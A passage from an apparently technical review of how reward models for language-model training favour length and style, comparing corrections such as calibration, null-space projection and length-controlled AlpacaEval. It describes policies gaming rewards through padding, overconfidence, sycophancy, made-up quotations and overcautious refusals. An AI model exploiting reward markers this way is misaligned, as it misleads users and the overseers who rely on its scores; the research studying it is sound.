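Always choosing the longer response would score 100% in the first column, and the researchers argue that the fitted curve is less accurate there because it removes this shortcut. The policies they trained support this. They had each reward model label pairs of responses, then trained a policy on those pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reinforcement learning stage. Using the fitted curve reduced the average answer length from 1,089 characters to 757 and raised the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the answers to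 the starting model's from 62% to 67%.

### How overcorrection happens

A correction can remove the credit for useful content along with the bias. Suppose a reward model's score is

score = quality + b × length

and quality itself rises by an average of c points per unit of length. The average score then rises with length at a rate of b + c. A correction that removes this whole trend leaves

corrected score = quality − c × length

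apart from a constant. For example, let b be 0.5 and c be 0.3 per hundred words. The table shows what 200 more words do to each score.

| What the additional words contain | Quality | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 0 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| The usual amount of useful content | +0.6 | +1.6 | 0 |
| Twice the usual amount | +1.2 | +2.2 | +0.6 |

The corrected score removes the original score's reward for padding, but it also gives no reward for an ordinary amount of useful content, so training on it doesn't encourage a policy to include that content. Lengths and scores alone aren't enough to separate b from c, which requires an independent measure of quality or pairs with the same content at different lengths. The same problem affects any method that aims for zero correlation with length, including *ODIN* and the verbosity adjustment in ArmoRM.

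Shinoda and colleagues measured the effect on RM-Bench, where the more elaborate answer is correct in the easy setting and wrong in the hard one. These results are for one of their two reward models.

| Correction | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Fitted calibration | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

Fitted calibration left overall accuracy unchanged. It replaced a bias toward elaborate answers with a bias against them that was about half as large, judging by the gap between the two settings.

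Policies can also overcorrect. When the researchers used their other reward model with the fixed penalty, a Llama policy's answers averaged 1,571 characters, down from 1,968 before this training. Its win rate on AlpacaEval was 40%, compared with 47% for a policy trained without the penalty. After an adjustment for length, the penalized policy had the higher win rate, 44% to 38%.

### When the question calls for a longer answer

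All these corrections treat length the same way for every question. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, object that people want more detail for some questions than for others. Their reward model separates length from quality, much as *ODIN* does, and then adds length back by an amount that depends on the question:

reward = quality score + g(question) × length score

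A third head learns g from the prompt alone. For the egg question g might be close to zero, while for a request to explain pensions to a beginner it might be large. Training combines a ranking loss on the total reward with terms that do three things:

- train the quality and length heads to predict people's preferences separately;
- raise the length head's correlation with word count and push the quality head's toward zero;
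- keep the two heads' weights at right angles, so that they draw on different information.

The researchers compared this with a standard reward model, *ODIN* and a method that balances lengths in the training data.

| Method | Overall accuracy | Errors when people preferred the longer response | Errors when people preferred the shorter response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
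| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| *ODIN* | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Length added back by question | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Balanced data and *ODIN* fixed many errors on pairs with a shorter winner, but created more errors on pairs with a longer one. The new method, which adds length back, avoided most of those extra errors. It also did best when the rewards were used to train policies with reinforcement learning. GPT-4o preferred the new method's policy to the standard one in 37% of cases and the standard one in 28%, and the rest were ties. Against the standard policy, *ODIN*'s policy won 28% and lost 31%, and the balanced-data policy won 25% and lost 45%.

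The researchers grouped pairs by the length of the winner, not by anything in the prompt, so these error rates don't show that g identifies the right questions. Better evidence comes from four online forums on subjects such as cooking and legal advice. The new model relied more on length in forums where people tended to rate longer answers higher, and it followed this pattern more closely than *ODIN* did.

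A policy can't raise g because it can't change the question. But where g is high, padding still increases the reward, because the length head rewards word count whether or not the words are useful. The method therefore corrects the average reward for length on each kind of question, but still relies on the quality head to distinguish detail from filler.

### Removing a direction inside the reward model

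A reward model represents a response as a list of numbers, called an activation vector, before scoring it. The score is usually a weighted sum of those numbers, score = w · h, where h is the activation vector and w is the list of weights. If a marker shifts activations in a consistent direction, a developer can remove that direction.

Fein and colleagues do this with null-space projection. To find the direction for length, they average the activations of verbose correct answers, subtract the average for concise correct answers to the same questions, and scale the result to length 1. Calling this direction p, they replace each activation vector with

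h′ = h − α × (p · h) × p

Here α sets the strength of the subtraction, and α = 1 removes the direction completely. With several markers, the method first makes their directions perpendicular to one another and then subtracts each in turn.

Suppose, for example, that each answer is represented by two numbers, and that concise correct answers average (2, 1) while verbose ones average (5, 5). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives p = (0.6, 0.8). Let both weights be 1, so the score is the sum of the two numbers.

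- **A short correct answer** has activations (4, 1) and scores 5. Its component along p is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.2. Subtracting 3.2 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (2.08, −1.56), which scores 0.52.
- **A long wrong answer** has activations (3, 5) and scores 8. Its component along p is 5.8. Subtracting 5.8 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (−0.48, 0.36), which scores −0.12.

The short correct answer now scores higher than the long wrong one, which had led by three points. At α = 0.5, the long answer would still lead, 3.94 to 2.76. Above α = 1, the score penalizes movement along p.

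The projection can also weaken the reward for accuracy. Suppose the first number in the example represents accuracy. Adding 1 to it raised the score by 1 before the projection, but raises it by only 0.16 afterward, because the directions for accuracy and length partly overlap. The more they overlap, the more the projection reduces the reward for real quality.

In practice, removing the directions for length, hedging and position (a preference for options listed in a particular place) together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. All five reward models then came close to the ideal for hedging, which is to prefer the direct answer on questions they could answer correctly and the hedged answer on questions they got wrong. Variation by position fell significantly in three of the five models.

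Unlike a length penalty, projection can also correct a bias in either direction. In the older DeBERTa model, which favored long answers, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. In Skywork-Llama-8B, which penalized verbosity, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31.

Projection gave mixed results for stated confidence. At full strength, it raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one reward model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. The second model's confidence preferences already carried useful information, which projection removed along with the direction.

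The researchers could not reduce sycophantic agreement with users' wrong suggestions without side effects, such as less agreement with correct ones. They also think sensitivity to the style of particular language models is too entangled with content for a simple linear correction. Both cases fit the two-number example, in which a marker that overlaps heavily with useful information can't be removed on its own.

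Best-of-N sampling, with 64 candidates per prompt, was the closest the study came to testing a policy. Among answers to the same prompt, projection reduced the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.10 to 0.04. It also improved the length-adjusted win rate for four of the five reward models, and did better than fitted calibration on both measures. For this test, the researchers built a new length direction from general prompts instead of reusing the one from math problems, so developers may need a separate direction for each type of task.

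### Editing neurons or the final weights

Shinoda and colleagues intervene earlier, on individual neurons. They count five markers in 500 examples: length, paragraph breaks, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. For each marker, they find the neurons whose activity rises or falls with it most consistently, and fix those neurons at their median values. These neurons then have the same values for both responses in a pair, so they can no longer directly affect which response scores higher. The method assumes that markers influence the reward mainly through the selected neurons.

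The edits changed fewer than 2% of neurons and avoided the large swings that length corrections caused on RM-Bench, but they corrected little. Accuracy in the hard setting rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for one reward model and fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for the other. The second model still chose the longer response 63% of the time.

Policies trained on the edited rewards nevertheless tended to do better. With the first reward model, Llama's win rate rose from 47% to 50% and its length-adjusted win rate from 38% to 42%. Its answers stayed the same length, so shorter answers can't explain the gain.

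Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, leave the activations alone and edit the final weights:

w′ = w − α × P × w

P is the matrix that projects onto the directions to remove. With a single direction p, P × w is (p · w) × p. In the two-number example, subtracting this from the weights (1, 1) gives (0.16, −0.12), and the short and long answers again score 0.52 and −0.12. When the score is a weighted sum, editing the weights this way gives the same scores as projecting the directions out of the activations.

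Fein and colleagues choose the directions by comparing responses with and without a known marker, whereas *HARVE* averages the differences in activations across pairs in which the reward model scored a flawed answer above a good one. Most of the flawed answers concern law, policy and compliance. They cite invented authorities, skip required reasoning or leave out necessary caveats, and are almost the same length as the good answers.

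Across eight reward models, the edit raised accuracy on the targeted kinds of flaw by an average of 21.1 percentage points, 13.7 points more than the better of two attempts at fine-tuning on similar examples. Accuracy on the other kinds of flaw fell slightly for three of the models. The researchers chose strengths between 1.1 and 2.5, which subtract more than the whole component, so the reward penalizes what it used to favor. They tuned the strength partly on RM-Bench, so the gains on that benchmark are weaker evidence than the results on the targeted flaws.

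They also tested whether style explained why the flawed answers had scored higher. They estimated a general style direction by comparing the longest good answers with the shortest. Removing only that direction lowered accuracy on the targeted flaws by 0.8 points on average, while removing the full directions raised it by 16.7 points in the same analysis. A developer who corrects only for length and polish would therefore miss most of what led these reward models to prefer flawed answers.

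### Keeping a fixed mix of named attributes

Bias can build up when training runs in rounds. In each round, the policy generates new responses, a reward labels the better ones, and the next round starts from the policy trained on those labels. If the reward slightly favors detailed answers, each round can produce more of them than the last.

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, use named attributes to limit this drift:

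1. GPT-4o reads 10,000 comparisons and infers which features decided each one. It picks one feature from each of five groups: style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. The style group, for instance, includes clarity, conciseness and format.
2. Classifiers learn to predict suitable features from the prompt alone.
3. For new prompts, the method adjusts these predictions so that the overall mix matches the original comparisons.
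4. A language model turns the chosen features into instructions, which the policy reads before it answers.

Suppose conciseness was the deciding style feature in 40% of the original comparisons, but the classifier predicts it for only 20% of new prompts. The third step raises its probability across those prompts until the average is 40%, changing the predictions as little as possible overall.

The table shows results after four rounds. The win rates are against GPT-4 and include an adjustment for length.

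| Training method | Win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from the policy's own preferences | 14.2% | 2,412 |
| Labels from a separate reward model | 13.1% | 1,709 |
| Separate reward model with a length penalty | 12.2% | 1,689 |
| Own preferences, random features | 11.6% | 1,211 |
| Own preferences, predicted features | 12.5% | 1,226 |
| Own preferences, predicted features in a fixed mix | 15.2% | 1,187 |

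Answers were about half as long even when the method assigned features at random, so most of the reduction in length came from the instructions rather than from keeping the mix fixed. Keeping the mix fixed did improve quality, raising the win rate from 12.5% to 15.2%. Accuracy on tests of harmlessness and honesty also rose over the four rounds with the full method, while it fell with the two ordinary methods.

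This is encouraging evidence for naming attributes, but it uses the names differently. A reward that adds up attribute scores keeps rising as the policy makes its answers seem more informative. Here, a fixed share of prompts specify conciseness, so the policy can't do well by making every answer look detailed. It could still learn a superficial version of each attribute, such as giving short answers that omit something important.

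The quotas are also only as good as the original comparisons and GPT-4o's interpretation of them. If annotators chose some answers because of their formatting, the method preserves that preference, and GPT-4o may describe it as a preference for clarity. The researchers acknowledge that a predefined list of features can't remove every bias.

### What each method requires

The methods that don't change the reward model are easy to try, but two of them have no results from a trained policy. "Best-of-N" in the last column means that the researchers used the corrected reward to select responses, not to train a policy.

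| Method | Labels needed | Retrain the reward model? | Markers covered | Tested on a trained policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the marker loses (Bharadwaj and colleagues) | Preference pairs, checked for each marker | Yes | Length, lists, jargon, flattery, vagueness | No |
| *RRM* | Preference pairs | Yes | Any that don't depend on the prompt | Yes |
| CROME (Srivastava and colleagues) | Preference pairs and a list of relevant attributes | Yes | Any, without naming them | Best-of-N |
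| Fixed-content and fixed-length pairs (Kim, Oh and Lee) | Preference pairs and checked rewrites | Yes | Length | Yes |
| *ODIN* | Preference pairs | Yes | Length | Yes |
| Fixed length penalty | None | No | Length | Yes |
| *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* | None | No | Mainly length | Yes |
| Bias fitting (Zhao and colleagues) | Preference pairs | Yes | Length | Yes |
| Length added back by question (Bu and colleagues) | Preference pairs | Yes | Length | Yes |
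| Null-space projection (Fein and colleagues) | Matched responses with and without the marker | No | Length, hedging, position; stated confidence in some models | Best-of-N |
| Neuron editing (Shinoda and colleagues) | 500 preference pairs with marker counts | No | Length, paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks, bold text | Yes |
| *HARVE* | Pairs of good and flawed answers | No | Selected kinds of misleading answer | No |
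| Fixed mix of attributes (Kim, Yoon and colleagues) | Preference pairs with inferred features | No separate reward model | No specific marker, though answers became shorter | Yes |

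## Checking whether training has moved to another marker

Most of the corrections described so far were reported with evidence that the reward depends less on length, and some with evidence that the trained policy writes less. Neither result rules out that the policy has learned another way to raise its score. If longer answers no longer score higher, answers that sound certain, agree with the user or refuse a difficult request might. Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where correcting for one surface marker shifts training pressure onto another.

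### A length penalty that also lowered accuracy

To look for substitution, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model. They subtracted a fixed price for length:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They trained four policies at each of three λ values (0, 4 and 8), changing only the random seed within each group. At λ = 8, a response gains 2.7 points for being 34 tokens shorter.

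They then tested the policies' knowledge with MMLU, which is multiple-choice, and TriviaQA, which consists of short factual questions without options. On TriviaQA, the policy also had to state the probability that its answer was right. In a third test, a user questioned the policy's answer, and the researchers counted how often the policy dropped a correct answer.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
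|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 26% | 25% | 30% | 41% |
| Correct answers dropped when questioned | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened responses and left MMLU accuracy unchanged, so a developer who checked only those two measures would have called it a success. But at λ = 8 the policies answered far fewer trivia questions correctly and were slightly more confident. Training without the penalty had neither effect, which is good evidence that the penalty caused both.

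The size of the effect is uncertain. At λ = 8, the 95% confidence interval for TriviaQA accuracy runs from 29% to 52%, and at λ = 4, the changes in accuracy and confidence could be due to chance. Neither setting clearly changed how often the policies gave in when questioned.

Most of the increase in overconfidence came from worse answers. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, and lost accuracy accounts for 15 of them. Lowering every stated probability would narrow the gap, but it wouldn't bring back the right answers or make the probabilities better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Without the penalty, a randomly chosen right answer had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen wrong one 72% of the time. At λ = 8 this fell to 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

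The evidence that accuracy fell is therefore stronger than the evidence that the training pressure moved onto confidence. The researchers did not test whether the reward model scored the new policies higher for sounding confident. They infer it because Fein and colleagues found a penalty for hedging, and Leng and colleagues found a preference for high stated confidence. Hedging also takes words, so a length penalty discourages it further. This explanation is plausible, but a strong length penalty might also have damaged the model's recall of facts in a way that multiple-choice questions don't detect. More refusals would also lower TriviaQA accuracy. The researchers think an increase in refusals is unlikely, but they didn't count them.

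Lamparth and colleagues cite two earlier results that make substitution more plausible. An independent audit of the same reward model tested 17 traits by rewriting responses without changing their length. The model rewarded 10 traits that a stronger judge disfavored, including triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official, so there were clearly other markers for a policy to exploit. The second result comes from a test of a similar length penalty on three larger models. Quality still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was overcautious refusals. That test didn't compare refusals with and without the penalty, so they may have occurred without it too.

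### How removing one marker can strengthen another

A small example shows how this can happen even when a correction does exactly what it should. Suppose a policy's answers vary in length and confidence, each measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's average. Both follow a bell curve, and their correlation is −0.5, because longer answers tend to hedge more. The reward is

0.5 × length + 0.3 × confidence

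Write y for the list of an answer's markers, g for their reward weights and Σ for the table of their variances and covariances. Under the reference policy, the probability of an answer is proportional to exp(−½ yᵀΣ⁻¹y). The optimum multiplies this by exp(reward/β), which gives

exp(−½ yᵀΣ⁻¹y + gᵀy/β)

Completing the square turns the exponent into −½ (y − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(y − m) plus a constant, where

m = Σg/β

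Training therefore leaves the spread of answers unchanged and moves their average by Σg/β. A marker's average depends on its own weight and on the weights of every marker correlated with it. The table shows the result at β = 1.

| Reward | Change in length | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35 | 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05 |
| Length weight removed | −0.5 × 0.3 = −0.15 | 0.30 |

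Removing the length weight makes confidence drift six times as far, although the reward for confidence is the same in both rows. Under the original reward, the pressure to write longer answers also produced more hedging, which held confidence down. The corrected reward gives no weight to length, but answers still end up shorter than the reference policy's because confident answers tend to be short.

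If the correlation were +0.5 instead, correcting the reward would lower the change in confidence from 0.55 to 0.30, even though the correction wasn't aimed at confidence. A developer therefore has to know how markers correlate in the policy's own answers.

This also matters for rewards based on named attributes, because the theory covers any reward that ends in a single number. Giving more weight to "concise" in effect penalizes length. But if raters overlook errors in authoritative answers, the "factual" score may rise with a confident tone, and the policy can still increase its reward by sounding more confident.

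### The possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues judge a correction by comparing two policies trained from the same reference policy, one on the original reward and the other on the corrected reward. They look at how the two differ in true quality and whether any surface marker other than the targeted one has changed.

| Outcome | True quality | Other surface markers |
|---|---|---|
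| Success | Rises | No change |
| Contaminated success | Rises | At least one changes |
| Substitution | Falls or stays the same | At least one changes |
| Overcorrection | Falls | No change |
| No effect | Stays the same | No change |

Under this classification, the length penalty at λ = 8 led to substitution. TriviaQA accuracy is the proxy for true quality here, and stated confidence is the other marker.

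Contaminated success is easy to overlook because the answers are better. It is worth its own category because developers usually correct a reward many times. If a length correction improves answers but also makes them more flattering, the next round of training starts from a more flattering policy.

Overcorrection has two possible causes, and a developer can tell them apart by trying weaker corrections. If subtracting half the length weight gives better answers than subtracting none, the full correction was too strong. If no partial correction helps, the correction is probably removing credit for something useful that comes with length.

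### Why an audit set can't tell these outcomes apart

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed from an audit set can reliably distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. Such scores include ranking accuracy, win rates, correlations with length and any combination of them. The result holds even if someone knows the true quality of every response in the set.

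The proof keeps the reward, the correction and the audit set fixed, and changes only the reference policy. The next table adapts the proof to the example above by adding accuracy, which stands for true quality and is unrelated to confidence. Removing the length weight of 0.5 changes the average of any other feature by −0.5 times that feature's correlation with length.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
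|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.25 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.25 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.25 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | Overcorrection |

Every row uses the same audit set, with the same responses and the same scores before and after the correction, so every statistic based on it is the same too. The audit set shows that the length weight fell to zero and the other weights didn't change. It can't show which kinds of answer a particular policy will write more often once length is no longer rewarded, because that depends on which qualities occur together in the policy's own writing.

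The proof needs an audit set that differs from the reference policy's usual output. A developer who draws the audit set from the reference policy and knows β can predict the outcome of training by weighting each response by exp(reward/β), but only if the sample contains the kinds of response that training will favor. In the earlier example of answers about boiling an egg, rambles made up 1% of the reference policy's answers and 98% of the trained policy's at β = 0.25. A sample of 100 answers from the reference policy has a 37% chance of containing no rambles.

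The theorem shows that audit scores can mislead, but not how often they do, and in practice they are somewhat informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation with policy quality of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. Reward models with similar accuracy still produced quite different policies. In a separate comparison of four reward models, the one with the best RewardBench score produced the worst policy, although the policies' average scores differed by only 1.2 points and each came from a single run. Audit scores are a reasonable way to reject poor reward models with little compute, but they are not enough to establish that a correction worked.

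The choice of audit set can also change the correction. In one simulation, the researchers used a reward that fell with length among short responses and rose with length among longer ones. An audit set of average-length responses gave an estimated length weight of +1.0, and the correction led to substitution. An audit set of much shorter responses gave an estimate of −1.4, so the correction added a reward for length, and the outcome was contaminated success.

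A second theorem states that testing the trained policies is enough to separate the outcomes. This is nearly true by definition, because the outcomes are defined by changes in average quality and average markers, which a developer can measure by sampling answers from both policies. The test needs only the answers, so it also works for methods such as DPO that have no separate reward model. Its conclusion is reliable only if the measure of quality and the list of markers are good.

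### Two corrections under best-of-N

The researchers next checked whether two published corrections still worked when a reward model chose among answers. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* subtracts the typical score for an answer's length, and Fein and colleagues' null-space projection removes a direction for length from the reward model's activations. A small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each of five reward models picked the answer it scored highest, with and without the corrections.

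Across all prompts together, calibration reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The table shows these within-prompt correlations for general requests from AlpacaEval. Its last two columns show how often a judge preferred the corrected reward's choice to the original reward's, after an adjustment for length.

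| Reward model | Correlation, uncorrected | Correlation, calibration | Correlation, projection | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.17 | +0.05 | +0.01 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.13 | −0.07 | +0.09 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.07 | −0.14 | +0.03 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
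| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.09 | −0.23 | +0.04 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration turned a preference for longer answers into a preference for shorter ones in all three Skywork models. This can happen when some questions get both longer answers and higher scores. Suppose two answers about boiling an egg have 100 and 200 words and both score 1, while two answers about pensions have 400 and 500 words and both score 4. Length makes no difference to the score within either question, but a straight line fitted to all four points rises by 0.9 per hundred words. Subtracting that line removes the overall correlation, but it also leaves the longer answer to each question 0.9 points below the shorter one, so best-of-N would choose the shorter answer every time.

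On grade-school math problems, calibration had the opposite effect. It left all five reward models favoring longer answers, and the four newer ones relied on length more than before. This could happen if harder problems lead to both longer answers and lower scores, because correcting the overall trend would then add points to longer answers. When AllenAI's model selected the answers, the share that were correct fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. Projection kept the within-prompt correlations close to zero and changed accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points for the four newer models. DeBERTa's accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4%.

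These results support checking a correction under the conditions in which developers will use it. They don't show that training moved to another marker, because nobody measured confidence or sycophancy in the selected answers. The drop in quality for some reward models could equally be due to overcorrection. The researchers also used calibration at one standard, untuned strength, and most of the differences in win rate are small. Lamparth and Fein helped design the projection method, so an independent comparison would be more convincing, although their results include a clear failure of it on AllenAI's model.

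The same gap can appear without a separate reward model. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of DPO in which the reward implied by the policy correlated only slightly with length on the original training data but substantially on the policy's own answers. A length penalty made the answers shorter, but in 11 of 12 settings with the penalty, length still explained 19–37% of the variation in the implied reward on those answers.

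### How length and sycophancy go together

A length correction can affect sycophancy if agreeing with someone takes fewer words than disagreeing. Lamparth and colleagues looked for this difference in an existing dataset of responses to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where Reddit users had judged the poster to be at fault. The dataset has 14,375 open-ended responses from eight models, and a language model had judged whether each response endorsed what the poster did.

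Endorsing responses were 124.5 characters shorter on average than the others, after accounting for the model and the post (95% confidence interval 109 to 140). This makes sense, since telling people they were wrong usually calls for explanation and tact. A length penalty could therefore favor endorsing responses even if endorsement itself earns no reward.

The result depends on how one measures sycophancy. In a separate query, the models also gave a simple verdict on each post. The length of the open-ended response had no clear relationship with whether that verdict sided with the post's author. The verdict and the endorsement label agreed on only 72% of responses. The conference abstract by Lamparth and colleagues states that the direction of the relationship reverses when human and model judges disagree, but the current version of the paper omits that claim.

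Results from other studies are also mixed. In one that the researchers cite, training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic and shortened their responses from 877 characters to 734. In another, a policy that learned to exploit a reward for verbosity also became more sycophantic, and one that learned to exploit a reward for sycophancy became more verbose. A developer therefore can't assume that a length penalty will either increase or reduce sycophancy. The penalized Llama policies did not clearly become more likely to give up correct answers, but that test covers only one kind of sycophancy, and the model already gave up most of its correct answers before training.

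### What published corrections report

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on correcting preference training and found none with enough evidence to establish success as they define it. They sorted the papers into three groups:

- **Five had evidence of lower quality in at least one setting.** For two of the five, the evidence comes from the best-of-N experiment above.
- **Twelve reported better policies but did not track enough other markers.** These include *ODIN*, *RRM*, CROME and the methods of Zhao and colleagues and of Kim, Oh and Lee.
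- **Thirteen did not measure what the correction itself did to policy quality.** Some never trained a policy, and others changed several things at once.

None of the 30 measured the trained policy's confidence, although confidence is one of the markers a length penalty is most likely to affect.

A correction rated "not established" may still have worked. Most of the twelve papers in the middle group probably describe real improvements, since their policies won more comparisons, usually with shorter responses. It is still unknown whether those policies also became more confident or agreeable, and whether a judge might have rewarded them for it.

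How well a correction works can depend heavily on the data. Singhal and colleagues balanced their training data so that longer responses didn't win more often than shorter ones. Against a policy trained the standard way, the resulting policy won 57% of comparisons on technical questions but only 44% on dialogue. Balancing barely reduced the correlation between reward and length on dialogue (from 0.67 to 0.62), so the policy got worse there and most of the bias remained.

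*Patterning in Practice*, a paper outside the group of failures, has a result that looks like substitution inside the reward model. Its method gives less weight to training pairs that teach a preference for style, but some of those pairs also taught the reward model to prefer a long, helpful answer to a short refusal. After retraining, accuracy fell by 44 points on a set of harmless requests where the helpful answer was also the more elaborate one. The reward model apparently relied less on style and favored refusals more. This may also be overcorrection, because the length of those helpful answers was partly useful information. Nobody trained a policy with the retrained reward model.

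### A checklist for testing a correction

Lamparth and colleagues turn their results into recommendations. The main ones are:

1. Optimize against the reward with and without the correction, using best-of-N or a short training run. Do this for at least two reference policies from different model families.
2. Compare the length, stated confidence and sycophancy of the resulting answers. Add other markers that the reward model might favor, such as formatting, hedging and refusals.
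3. Measure correctness in a way that doesn't depend on the reward.
4. Report the spread of the reward's scores on a fixed set of responses before and after the correction.

Testing with a second reference policy matters because the same correction can succeed with one policy and fail with another. It also doubles the number of training runs. Two reference policies, two rewards and four random seeds require 16 runs, so best-of-N, which doesn't require training the policy, is a sensible first step. It gives only a rough idea of what training will do, since it can select only from answers that the reference policy already writes.

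Researchers need an independent measure of correctness because a judge that uses the same criteria as the reward can make the same mistakes. If a rubric gives credit for disclaimers, a judge using that rubric will too. One test of correctness may not be enough either. Testing on MMLU alone would have missed the fall in accuracy on TriviaQA.

Correcting a reward usually changes the spread of its scores, which has the same effect as changing β. In the example with two markers, the standard deviation of the reward among the reference policy's answers is 0.44 before the correction and 0.30 after it. The smaller spread keeps the corrected policy closer to where it started, as if β had risen from 1 to 1.45. Rescaling the corrected reward to the original spread raises the change in confidence from 0.30 to 0.44, nearly nine times the original 0.05. A comparison that ignores spread would therefore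 understate the drift, a problem that can't be detected from ranking accuracy.

The developer should also decide beforehand how large a change has to be to count. The usual threshold for statistical significance gives a false alarm 5% of the time. With three unrelated markers, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14%. Lamparth and colleagues accept this extra risk because they would rather investigate a false alarm than miss a real change.

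*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of models trained for legal reasoning, shows why it helps to track several measures at once. The researchers deliberately used a reward that favored surface features, including citations, legal jargon and length. During training the smoothed reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, which would have looked like steady progress on its own, but a separate measure of true reward stayed near zero. All four features they tracked increased, and answers grew by 87 words on average, with many reaching the length limit. The study didn't test a correction, so it isn't a replication of reward bias substitution.

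### What the checklist can miss

A test can find drift only in the markers it measures. Even if length, confidence and sycophancy stay the same, the policy may have started to invent quotations or refuse more requests. Averages can also hide changes in a measured marker. If a policy becomes more confident on hard questions and less confident on easy ones, its average confidence may not change.

Only one experiment has tracked a trained policy as it switched to another marker after a correction. It used one reward model, one set of training prompts and one model with three billion parameters, so it doesn't meet the recommendation to test two reference policies. It also limited responses during training to 256 tokens. Larger models that write longer answers might respond to a length penalty by cutting real padding, or they might have more ways to make up the lost reward.

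The classification also depends on which features the developer declares to be surface markers before the test. Length is hard to classify because it is partly useful. If the developer counts it as part of quality, the test misses any drift toward longer answers. Similarly, if a correction raised accuracy and stated confidence by four points each, the policy would be no more overconfident than before, but the checklist would still classify the success as contaminated because confidence had changed. It would make more sense to track the gap between stated confidence and accuracy, which grew by 19 points under the strongest length penalty.

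## Comparing finished models with length and style held fixed

To find out whether a finished model is better than another, developers and customers show a judge answers from both and count the wins, since they usually can't inspect the reward used in training. If the judge favors the same surface markers as the reward did, a model that learned to write longer answers will win more often. Two public leaderboards estimate how much length and formatting affect the verdicts and remove that effect from the scores.

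### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval gives a model 805 instructions and compares its answers with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. A judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, estimates the probability that the model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. The judge tends to prefer longer answers. The developers at first did not correct for this, because people in their data showed a similar preference. After AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, it became clear that models could raise their win rates a great deal by writing longer answers.

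Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, therefore estimated what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. They fitted this regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model beats baseline) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

Here logistic(x) is 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), and the terms are:

- **Model:** θ_m − θ_b, the difference in general strength between the model and the baseline.
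- **Length:** φ × tanh(length gap / s), where s is the standard deviation of the gap.
- **Instruction:** (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x, where γ_x is the difficulty of instruction x for the baseline, and each ψ is how strongly that difficulty affects a model's chances.

The tanh function levels off, so a gap of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a gap of three as 0.995. The researchers correct the win rate by setting the length term to zero and averaging the predicted probabilities over all instructions. A model compared with itself still scores 50%.

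They tested the correction by telling models either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible.

| Model | Original win rate: concise / standard / detailed | Corrected win rate: concise / standard / detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 / 50.0 / 64.3 | 41.9 / 50.0 / 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 18.3 / 24.6 | 23.0 / 23.7 / 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 / 15.8 / 23.2 | 21.6 / 30.2 / 33.8 |
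| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 / 9.2 / 12.8 | 15.8 / 19.3 / 22.0 |

Changing one line in the prompt could shift GPT-4 Turbo's original win rate by 41 points, but its corrected win rate by only 10. The correction reduced the shift for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 only from 14 points to 12, and slightly increased it for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Some of the remaining shift may be legitimate, since a model that tries to be concise can leave out things the judge wanted.

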